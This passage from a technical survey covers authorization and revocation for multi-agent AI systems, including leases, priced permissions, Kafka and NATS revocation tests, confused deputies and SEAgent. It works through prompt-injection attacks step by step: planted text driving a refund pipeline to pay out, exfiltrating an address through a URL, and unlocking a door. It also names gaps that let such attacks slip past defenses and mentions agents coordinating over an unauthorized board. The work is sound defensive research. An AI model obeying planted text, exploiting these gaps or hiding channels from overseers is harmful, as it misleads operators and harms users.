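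The testers may have been less careful in a test environment than they would be with their own code. Those who clicked through quickly may also have reached 50 prompts more often, which would exaggerate the effect of fatigue. Anthropic was also using the results to argue for its own product, a model that reviews actions in place of the user and blocked 89% of the same commands.

Users also avoid prompts by writing standing rules. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that always allows certain shell commands. Such a rule can make a permission permanent when only one task needed it.

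A reviewing model can misjudge how far an approval extends. In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorized, the model missed 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it recognized the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent. A lease leaves less room for this mistake because it specifies the operation, the resource and the end time. Zhou and Zhang suggest letting one approval cover all the calls that carry out the same decision, and asking again only when the agent needs more authority.

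### Elastic least privilege

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, October 2026) proposes charging agents for temporary authority so that fewer requests need a person's decision. The paper does not include an experimental evaluation.

Each agent has a baseline of permissions it holds by default and an envelope, which is the most it may hold unless its owner changes the policy. A ceiling always forbids certain operations and combinations of permissions. For example, following the Agents Rule of Two, an agent may not together have access to untrusted input, access to sensitive data, and the ability to communicate externally or change something.

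The price depends first on the operation's weight (1 for reading, 3 for writing, 9 for administering). A multiplier then raises the price as the session approaches a forbidden combination. If the session has a fraction φ of the forbidden properties, the multiplier is

s = 1 / (1 − φ).

With one of the three properties, s = 1/(1 − 1/3) = 1.5. With two, s = 3. With all three, the price would be infinite, but the issuer refuses such a request before calculating any price.

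Repeated requests cost more too. Each lease has a factor h, which starts at 1 and rises with every earlier request, including refused ones. The effect of each earlier request halves after a fixed time. The total cost per minute is

s × Σ h · w, taken over every lease the agent holds,

where w is the weight. The agent pays from a budget that refills steadily up to a maximum. If the budget runs out, the issuer ends all the leases. More powerful permissions also have shorter leases: in the paper's example, up to 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing.

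The agent pays for the permissions it holds, whether or not it uses them. Its planner (the model that chooses its actions) receives the price of each option in advance and the current cost of unused permissions, and it can release a permission early to save money.

The idea of pricing access predates AI agents. In 2004, JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, proposed risk tokens for access to classified documents. One token would represent the risk of letting an average employee with Secret clearance read one document on screen for a day. Later schemes added markets in such tokens and periodic budgets for exceptional access. The closest predecessor is budget-aware role-based access control, from 2012–13, which charged users more for powerful roles and in which fast spending could lead to an audit. Its designers worried that budgeting would burden users, and that people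 might spend leftover budget before it expired. Comparing prices doesn't burden an AI agent, but the threat of an audit doesn't deter it, so the issuer has to enforce the budget.

### The worked example

In the example, a coding agent's user maintains public repository A, contributes to public repository D and owns 48 private repositories. The agent's baseline lets it read issues on A and D. Because strangers can write those issues, every session starts with one of the three properties. The budget holds 600 units and refills at 5 per minute.

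| Minute | Event | Cost per minute afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | To fix a failing build, the agent gets permission to read A's code | 1.5 |
| 46 | It gets permission to write to A | 14 |
| 52 | It finishes the fix and releases both permissions | 0 |
| 92 | In a new session, planted text in an issue on D leads it to request a private repository | 3.5 |
| 96 | It asks to open a pull request on D, and the ceiling forbids it | still rising |
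| 99 | It gets permission to read an eighth private repository | 49.3 |
| 100 | It can't afford a ninth, so the issuer asks the owner | 49.3 |
| Just after 110 | The budget runs out and all eight permissions end | 0 |
| 125 | It asks again to open a pull request, and the ceiling still forbids it | 0 |
| 130 | The request to the owner expires unanswered | 0 |

In the build fix, write permission gives the session a second property, which raises the multiplier from 1.5 to 3. Reading and writing together would use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units per minute, and the earlier request raises this to 14. The whole fix uses 93 units. If the agent had requested both permissions for 20 minutes at the start, it would have used 240 units and held write access more than three times as long.

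The ceiling stops the agent from publishing private code during the attack. The second attempt also fails, because the session keeps its properties after the permissions end. The budget limits the agent to eight repositories and makes the issuer show the owner one suspicious request, which grows to cover 22 more. But the agent can read each of those eight repositories for 11 to 18 minutes, and copying a secret may take only seconds.

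The ceiling works only if someone labels every tool correctly. If a tool that can reach the internet lacks the label for external communication, the agent could use it to send the code out. The ceiling also blocks legitimate work, such as moving private code to a public repository, unless the owner makes an exception. An attacker could stop useful tasks by using up the budget. The parameters are illustrative, so the example doesn't show whether real planners would respond to the prices.

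### Removing one grant or changing a role

An operator sometimes has to withdraw a permission before it expires. Suppose copy 17 of the 50 records researchers starts behaving strangely. If each copy has its own grant, the operator can remove copy 17's permission to publish to `notes.records` without affecting the others. If the permission comes only from a shared role, removing it from the role stops all 50 from publishing. Taking copy 17 out of the role would remove every permission the role gives it. To block only its publishing to `notes.records`, the operator would need a separate deny rule. The role is more convenient if every copy must stop publishing.

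Delegation complicates revocation because one agent may work for several others. *VERA* (2026) represents delegations as a graph, with an arrow from each agent to those it authorizes. When an operator removes an arrow, an agent should lose its authority only if no other path authorizes it. If the refund system and an auditing program use the same helper, revoking the refund system's delegation shouldn't stop the audit. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, add that the helper must explicitly switch to its remaining authority. Otherwise it might finish a revoked refund job using the auditing program's permission.

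### What can continue after revocation

Zhu and Wang warn that tasks and permissions may remain active after they appear to have ended. A service that confirms a cancellation may only have tried to cancel the task. When a process exits, the jobs it gave to other services may continue. After a token is revoked, other tokens derived from it may still work.

| What remains | How it can still have an effect | What the operator can do |
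|---|---|---|
| Open subscription | A broker that checks permission only at subscription keeps delivering messages | Close the connection or check every delivery |
| Queued message | The broker accepted it before the revocation | Remove it or have the receiver check again |
| Cached result | The process keeps its copy of the data | Discard the cache and the context |
| Retry | A second attempt may repeat an action that already succeeded | Use one identifier for all attempts |
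| Sub-agent | It has its own process and perhaps its own credential | Stop it and revoke its credential too |

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that sub-agents can keep running unnoticed after someone stops their supervisor, and recommends passing the stop signal down to them. It also recommends rechecking authorization at every privileged step, especially after a delay or a retry.

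Retries are difficult because the operator may not know what happened the first time. Suppose the payer sends a $40 refund and gets no reply. Revoking its permission prevents another attempt, but the first may have gone through. Zhou and Zhang recommend checking with the payment service and treating the money as possibly spent until it replies. A shared identifier lets the service recognize a repeated request, but if an agent reacts to the missing reply by splitting the refund into two payments of $20, the service may not recognize them as the same refund.

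### Delayed effects in Kafka, NATS and other services

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Does Authorization End?*, tested this problem in four real systems. The basic method was to pause work after it was authorized, change the permission or the data, wait for the system to report success, and then release the paused work.

| System | What still happened | Trials | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | A merge included code that changed after the review | 25 of 25 | Tie the merge to the reviewed version |
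| Kubernetes, changed object | The system saved an object that became unsafe after the check | 25 of 25 | Check the final object |
| Kubernetes, deleted permission | The system carried out a request it had already accepted | 30 of 30 | Check the permission again |
| NATS, repeated delivery | One authorized action had two effects | 10 of 10 | Give the action one identifier |
| NATS, deleted messages | The receiving program acted on a message it already had | 30 of 30 | Wait for the program to finish |
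| Kafka | A message entered the topic after the deletion of the sender's permission | 10 of 10 | Wait for earlier requests to finish |

In the trials, the repairs eliminated the unwanted effects and let all the authorized work finish. But the failures occurred every time because Santos-Grueiro controlled the timing, so the trials don't show how often such failures happen in practice. Santos-Grueiro also designed both the models and the tests. The results also don't show that the products failed to work as promised. The NATS maintainers said the behavior Santos-Grueiro reported was intended.

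After Kafka reports that it has deleted a permission, a broker that hasn't received the change may still accept new messages under that permission. Once every broker has applied the change, none will authorize new messages under the old permission, but a request that passed the check earlier can still add its message to the topic. In the refund system, an approval could therefore appear in `approvals` after every broker had revoked the approver's permission.

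Santos-Grueiro's repair, Effect Fence, tracks each request from the permission check until Kafka stores the message. A revocation blocks new requests and reports success only after the earlier ones have finished. In tests with three brokers, the full version reduced throughput by a median of 18.9% with 32 simultaneous senders and 15.0% with 128, though results varied widely between runs. The tests didn't cover transactions, network failures between brokers or general changes to the set of brokers.

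An empty queue can mislead an operator because a program may still be acting on a message it received before the queue was emptied. In the NATS test with deleted messages, NATS correctly reported no stored messages and none awaiting delivery or acknowledgment. But a program had received a message before the deletion, and it went on to publish the resulting record. Similarly, emptying `approvals` won't stop a payment if the payer has already read the approval.

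The repair for repeated delivery works only while NATS can still recognize a repeated identifier, which it does for a set period. When Santos-Grueiro retried after 0.8 seconds with a period of 0.5 seconds, both attempts took effect.

### Withdrawing authority from one process

Suppose the logs show that copy 17 of the records researcher has been reading orders that have nothing to do with its tickets. Zhu and Wang would first stop new grants, then block the old authority at each resource, and then account for unfinished work. In their simulated tests, which used no real services, cancellation alone didn't prevent a scheduled action from taking effect, and neither did stopping new grants. The action failed only when the resource also refused it. For copy 17, the operator could proceed as follows:

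1. Tell the issuer to refuse copy 17 any new credential, lease or renewal.
2. Block copy 17 at each resource. The order database rejects the identifier in its macaroon, which also stops any helper using a narrower version of that token. The broker removes its topic permissions and closes its connection. The payment service holds refunds for the tickets it handled.
3. Test the blocks by sending the broker and the database requests that they should now refuse.
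4. Stop copy 17 and its helpers, and keep their logs. If the operator had done only this, a stolen copy of the token would still work.
5. Find the messages copy 17 sent to `notes.records` and every proposal or approval that relied on them. This is easier if each copy has its own topic or signs its messages.
6. Restart work on the affected tickets with new contexts, so that the planner doesn't reuse copy 17's notes.
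7. Ask the payment service about any refund whose outcome is unclear. Zhu and Wang treat missing evidence as an unknown result, so the operator shouldn't declare the revocation complete just because a request has timed out.
8. Give the tickets to another copy, and release each held refund only after checking it against the order database.

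## What a compromised process can still reach

Until someone notices it, a compromised process such as copy 17 can use its own permissions and send messages that lead other processes to use theirs. Narrow grants firmly limit the direct harm but do less to limit the indirect harm, because the process causes it with messages the policy allows.

### Permissions and authority

*Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) distinguishes a program's permissions, the operations it may perform itself, from its authority, which covers every effect it can cause, including effects through other programs. Suppose Alice may read a file and Bob may not. If the system lets Alice send messages to Bob, and she sends him copies of the file, Bob has the authority to read it without the permission. Miller and Shapiro found it unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder's principle calls for least permission or least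 authority, and considered the difference enormous.

How much authority the 14 grants in the refund table leave each process depends on which processes can send messages to which others.

### Who can influence whom

The refund system can be drawn as a graph, with an arrow from process i to process j if i may publish to a topic that j may read:

i → j if Pub(i) ∩ Sub(j) ≠ ∅.

Six processes can have 6 × 5 = 30 arrows between them. Per-process grants produce seven, one for each topic. The front, researcher and finance roles produce 16: two within the front role, two within the finance role, four in each direction between front and researcher, and four from front to finance. A single shared role produces all 30.

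An arrow shows only direct influence. If the planner repeats a false statement from the web researcher, the web researcher has also influenced whoever reads the planner's message.

| | Per-process grants | Three roles | One shared role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered pairs with a direct arrow | 7 | 16 | 30 |
| Ordered pairs connected directly or through others | 18 | 22 | 30 |
| Processes the web researcher can message directly | 1 | 2 | 5 |
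| Processes it can influence at all | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Fewest processes between it and the payer | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Per-process grants remove 23 of the 30 direct one-way links between processes, but only 12 of the 30 connections when indirect routes are included. The web researcher can message only the planner, but through the planner it can influence the records researcher and the approver, and through the approver it can influence the payer. Only intake is out of reach, because it doesn't subscribe to anything.

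Under the three roles, the shortest path to the payer runs through the planner alone, because the finance role lets the payer read `proposals`. A payer that works as designed doesn't subscribe to that topic, so in practice the attack would still have to get past the approver. Miller and Shapiro explain that a graph of permissions can reliably rule out influence where there is no path, but can otherwise show only that influence is possible. A path has an effect only if the programs along it pass something on.

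One-way topics also prevent a compromised payer from sending planted text back to the planner. If the same processes used two-way connections instead, the seven arrows would become ten, and every process could influence every other.

### Getting past the intermediaries

Suppose hidden text on a courier's page takes over the web researcher. The attack could then proceed like this:

1. The web researcher publishes to `notes.web` that the courier has lost the parcel for order 1182.
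2. The planner believes the note and publishes a proposal for a full refund.
3. The approver sees a plausible reason and publishes an approval.
4. The payer sends the money.

The broker allows every message in this attack. Under a single shared role, the web researcher could have published the approval itself. Default-deny forces the attack to go through the planner and the approver. Either could detect the problem and refuse, but the policy doesn't guarantee that.

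The web researcher can also get data it has no permission to read. It might claim in its note that the courier needs the customer's address to trace the parcel. The planner asks the records researcher for the address, receives it on `notes.records` and includes it in a new assignment on `tasks.web`. The web researcher then puts the customer's address in the URL of a page it requests. The broker allows these messages too, though a separate grant for each ticket would limit the theft to one customer's address per ticket.

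How often the intermediaries would comply depends on the model. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) summarizes tests of 27 models in which planted text presented an unauthorized action as a necessary part of the user's task. On average, the 15 flagship models attempted the action in 18.9% of trials, and the 12 cheaper ones in 60.3%. The wording also mattered. Mistral Large attempted the action in 2.7% of trials when the planted text was crude and in 45.9% when it seemed part of the task.

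As a rough illustration, suppose the planner and the approver each go along with the attack at these rates, independently. The attack would then succeed in 0.189² ≈ 3.6% of attempts with flagship models and 0.603² ≈ 36% with cheaper ones. An attacker who made 20 attempts against the flagship models would have about a 52% chance of succeeding at least once. The two processes may also fail together, especially if they run on the same model, and then the second adds little protection. The real rates could be quite different, because the tests involved single agents and a false claim about a parcel is harder to recognize than an order to redirect money.

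An intermediary protects more reliably when it checks claims against another source. If the approver could look up prices in the order database, fixed code could reject a $900 refund on a $40 order, regardless of the planner's output. The approver would need a new permission for this, so the narrowest set of grants isn't always the safest. The lookup wouldn't help verify facts available only from the courier.

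### The confused deputy

In the theft of the address, the records researcher is a confused deputy, a process tricked into using its legitimate permissions by someone who lacks them. The name comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" about a company that rented out computer time.

The company's compiler, a program that translates users' code, collected statistics in a file in its own directory, so the company gave it permission to write to any file there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the compiler's directory. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it replaced the billing records with debugging output.

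Hardy considers several repairs and finds a problem with each. The compiler couldn't reject every file in another directory, because users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to overwrite the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever the company added one. The underlying problem was that the compiler had authority from both the company and the user, and couldn't specify which to use. The company added a way to switch between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two.

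Hardy's solution was to use capabilities. The compiler holds one for the statistics file, and the user supplies another for the debugging output. Each capability both identifies a file and permits writing to it, so a user who can't write to the billing file can't give the compiler a capability for it. Miller and Shapiro use two Unix commands to show the difference between passing a file's name and passing access to it. `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives the copying program two names, so the program needs permission to open any file the user might name. `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt` has the same result, but the program receives two files that are already open and needs no other access.

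In the refund system, each ticket could carry a token for its own order, and the records researcher could go without standing access to the database. Software outside the model should attach the token to the call, because a model that held several tokens could be persuaded to use the wrong one. The false claim about the lost parcel could still succeed, because that ticket's token would allow a refund for order 1182.

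Common agent software makes confused deputies easy to build. Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. By default, all of them limit which tools an agent can use, but none checks the values in each call against a policy. In a test with a simulated merchant, LangChain carried out a call that redirected the merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. Developers can add their own check on tool calls, so Mellafe Zuvic doesn't present this as a flaw in one product, but there is a risk that developers will assume the framework already has such a check.

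### How a search agent opened a door

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* demonstrates a confused deputy among AI agents in AIOS-AutoGen, a framework that sends each message to every agent. A user installs a web browser app from an outside source. The app includes a search agent with hidden instructions to ask the smart lock agent to unlock the front door before every search. When the user searches for something, the search agent, which has no access to the lock, broadcasts the unlock request, and the lock agent unlocks the door.

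The researchers found that text planted in a search result could make the search agent send the same request even if the agent wasn't malicious. The attack also worked on AutoGen alone and on a version of AIOS in which agents message one another individually, so ending the broadcasts wouldn't have been enough to stop it. These were demonstrations, and the paper doesn't report how often the attack succeeded.

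Even when the sequence of calls is fixed in advance, untrusted text can still change their arguments. CaMeL is a defense in which one model plans the calls from the user's request alone, and another processes untrusted text but can't call tools. In one test, a homeowner asked CaMeL to give his daughter access to the house, using the ID in a recent message. Text planted in that message supplied a different ID. CaMeL read the message and granted access, as planned, but to the wrong person. The refund system has the same weakness, because its route from ticket to payment is fixed but the content of the messages isn't.

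### SEAgent's labels and path rules

The same paper presents SEAgent, which decides whether to allow a tool call by looking at what influenced it. Someone first labels each agent, tool and database. An agent is either trusted or unfiltered, which here means that nobody has verified it. A tool gets five labels:

- whether it acts on local, external or physical things
- whether it reads, writes or executes
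- how sensitive the operation is
- whether its results are trustworthy
- whether its results are personal

During a task, SEAgent builds a graph of who has sent information to whom. It adds an arrow from sender to recipient for each message between agents, from agent to tool for each tool call, and from tool to agent for each result. Before each call runs, SEAgent checks the graph against rules that describe forbidden paths. In the door attack, the graph has a path from the search agent to the lock agent to the unlocking tool. One rule forbids any path from an unfiltered agent to a tool of more than low sensitivity, however many agents lie between them, so SEAgent blocks the call.

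The broker's rules for `approvals` depend only on who is publishing, while a path rule also takes account of what influenced the publisher. For the refund system, an administrator might write:

```
Goal deny
Path tool:$A -> * -> tool:pay
Rule A.integrity=="UNFILTERED"
```

This rule stops the lost-parcel attack, because the courier's page influenced the payment. But it also stops every legitimate refund that relied on a courier's page, since the path is the same. SEAgent can ask a person to approve the payment instead of refusing it, but then someone has to review all those refunds. An exception for paths that go through the approver would also let the attack through. Path rules work best when legitimate tasks rarely follow the forbidden path, such as one from a web search to unlocking a door.

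SEAgent clears both its graph of influences and the agents' context after each round, which begins with a user's request and ends when the agents stop making calls. A separate model then selects the earlier messages and results that the next request needs, and SEAgent restores their part of the graph. If the graph covered everything an agent had ever read, a web search in the morning could block an unrelated request in the afternoon. If SEAgent cleared only the graph, an agent could still follow a planted instruction to wait for the next request before acting.

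### What the SEAgent tests measured

The researchers tested four kinds of rule on two benchmarks. They compared SEAgent with an undefended agent and with IsolateGPT, which gives each tool its own isolated model and has a central model plan the work. The table shows how often attacks succeeded.

| Test | No defense | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent: planted text triggers a harmful tool | 7–22% | 0% | 0% |
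| InjecAgent: planted text steals data | 43–46% | 0% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, extended: planted text in a reference database | 50–80% | 43–55% if the central model reads it, 3–6% if a tool's model does | 0% |
| AgentDojo, all tasks | 39.1% | 0.8% | 0% |

The zeros are impressive, but the rules closely match the tests. In InjecAgent, attackers always send stolen data out with an email tool, and SEAgent's rule against data theft names that tool. The rule wouldn't apply if an agent put the data in the URL of a web page it requested. The rule against planted text covers only tools that write or execute, so it wouldn't apply either if the page-fetching tool were labeled "read".

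SEAgent allows any call that no rule matches, so both gaps would let data out. A wrong label can also silently disable a rule. For example, labeling the search agent in the door attack as trusted exempts it from the rule about unfiltered agents. Labels don't change while the system runs, so an agent correctly labeled "trusted" keeps that label even after an attacker takes it over.

The researchers measured false alarms on API-Bank, a set of 214 ordinary tasks. SEAgent wrongly blocked two of them, both because an agent had used Wikipedia before trying to record health data or book an appointment. The paper suggests labeling Wikipedia as trusted. That would remove the false alarms, but it would also give attackers a way past the rule, because anyone can edit Wikipedia.

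SEAgent was about as accurate as the undefended agent in this test, which left out the model that selects earlier messages. With that model included, SEAgent's average accuracy was 68.3%, compared with 73.0% for the undefended agent. On tasks that needed two tools, its accuracy was 50.0%, compared with 74.4%.

There is less evidence for multi-agent systems. The researchers found no large benchmark for confused deputies, so their only evidence that SEAgent stops them is the door example. They also tested a group of nine agents on travel tasks and a group of five on mortgage tasks. SEAgent completed slightly more travel tasks than the baseline, and 63% of mortgage tasks compared with the baseline's 52%. But the researchers used no labels and enforced no rules in those tests, so the results don't show how many legitimate tasks the rules would block.

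### Which groups can cause an outcome

SEAgent evaluates one call at a time, whereas Chen and colleagues measure what a whole system can do and how many principals have to take part. For each outcome, such as deleting a file outside the project, AuthorityLens searches for minimal sufficient coalitions, which are groups of principals that can bring about the outcome on their own but couldn't if any member left.

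To make the company send a refund with a matching approval in `approvals`, an attacker needs to compromise both the approver and the payer under per-process grants. Under the three roles, the attacker needs only the payer, because the finance role lets the payer publish the approval. If the attacker only wants the refund sent, with or without a matching approval, the payer alone is enough under either scheme, unless the payment service requires the approver's signature.

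AuthorityLens calculates two figures for the whole system. If m(x) is the size of the smallest coalition for outcome x, then

v = outcomes the system can cause / all outcomes listed, and

m̄ = the average of m(x) over the outcomes it can cause.

It also scores each principal by averaging 1/d over all the listed outcomes, where d is the size of the smallest minimal coalition that includes the principal and can cause the outcome. An outcome the principal can cause alone adds 1 to the total, one it needs one partner to cause adds 1/2, and one it can't help cause adds nothing.

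Chen and colleagues applied this to 599 outcomes and 13 configurations of three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, OpenCode and Gemini CLI. These are seven of the configurations:

| Configuration | Possible outcomes, of 599 | Average principals needed | Main assistant's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, asks for approval | 597 | 1.467 | 0.764 |
| Codex, full access | 599 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, Build mode | 537 | 1.000 | 0.896 |
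| Gemini CLI, default | 552 | 1.857 | 0.527 |
| Gemini CLI, default with model review | 552 | 2.837 | 0.338 |
| Gemini CLI, "Yolo" mode | 552 | 1.013 | 0.916 |
| Gemini CLI, "Yolo" with model review | 552 | 1.993 | 0.468 |

Codex's full-access mode adds only two outcomes, but it also lets the assistant reach 279 others that previously required the user. Comparing only what the two modes can do would miss this second, larger change.

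Adding an agent can duplicate authority instead of dividing it. OpenCode's Explore agent is meant for looking through code, but like the main agent, it can cause all 537 outcomes by itself. Chen and colleagues call this replication, and distinguish it from separation, in which no outcome can happen unless the new agent takes part. If the refund company adds a second approver, an attacker has to get past only one of the two, unless the company requires both to approve each refund. A reviewer can also add authority. In the Codex mode where a model reviews requests instead of the user, the reviewer can cause 134 outcomes without the assistant.

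These figures show how many principals must take part, but an attacker may not have to control all of them. An attacker who controls the assistant only needs the reviewer to approve, and AuthorityLens counts a careless reviewer the same as a careful one. It also gives every outcome equal weight. Chen and colleagues may have missed some routes, so the systems may be able to cause more outcomes than they counted, with fewer participants.

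### Measuring influence across an organization

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* models influence between agents as a graph. Like the refund graph, it has an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something the second can read. Agents that communicate directly have arrows both ways, because even a reply could contain planted text. The paper defines an agent's effective autonomy as every action it can perform itself, plus every action of the agents it can reach along the arrows.

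Under per-process grants, the web researcher's effective autonomy includes 13 of the 14 topic permissions, all except intake's. Under the three roles or a single shared role, it includes all 14. The measure therefore barely distinguishes the narrowest design from the broadest, because it treats every intermediary as fully obedient. That assumption is safe for a first check, but it leaves out any protection that the planner and the approver provide between the web researcher and the payer.

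To keep the graph manageable, the theory leaves out influence that stays within a small part of the organization. It arranges resources in a tree of divisions and departments and defines the distance between two actions on different resources as

d = F · 2^−(2D + 1),

where D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and F runs from 1 to 2 depending on how sensitive they are. In the paper's example, a finance resource and an engineering resource have D = 1 and F = 1.75, so d ≈ 0.219. Two resources in the same finance team have D = 3, so d ≈ 0.014. An arrow counts only if the greatest distance between the actions it connects reaches a threshold, which the example sets at the finance–engineering distance.

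With that threshold, the refund system would have no arrows if all seven topics belonged to one team, because every distance would be too small to count. The web researcher could still influence a payment. A threshold of zero would restore the seven arrows. The theory may therefore be more useful for finding unexpected links between departments than for examining a single workflow.

It also flags dangerous combinations, such as an agent that can influence the agent that decides on its requests. The finance role creates this combination by letting the payer publish to `approvals`, which the approver can read. Per-process grants prevent it because they don't let the payer publish anything. Another dangerous combination is an agent that authorizes access and can also influence the agent that receives it. This describes the approver and the payer under any of the grants, so the check would flag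 the refund system even when it works as intended. The paper treats such a result as a reason for review, not as proof of a fault. It illustrates the method with an invented company and doesn't test it on a real one.

### Channels missing from the graph

All these calculations depend on knowing every way the processes can communicate, and the refund graph includes only the seven topics. If the web researcher and the payer can both use the same temporary folder, the web researcher may be able to leave text there for the payer to read, with no planner or approver in between. A shared cache or a comment field in the order database could be used the same way. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes supposedly isolated agents that coordinated over a message board nobody had authorized.

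An operator can look for such channels by listing every place each process can read from or write to, including files and outside services, and then redrawing the graph. Default-deny should apply to those places as well as to the topics. If the payer can open network connections only to the broker and the payment service, and shares no files with the other processes, planted text has far fewer ways to reach it without going through the approver.
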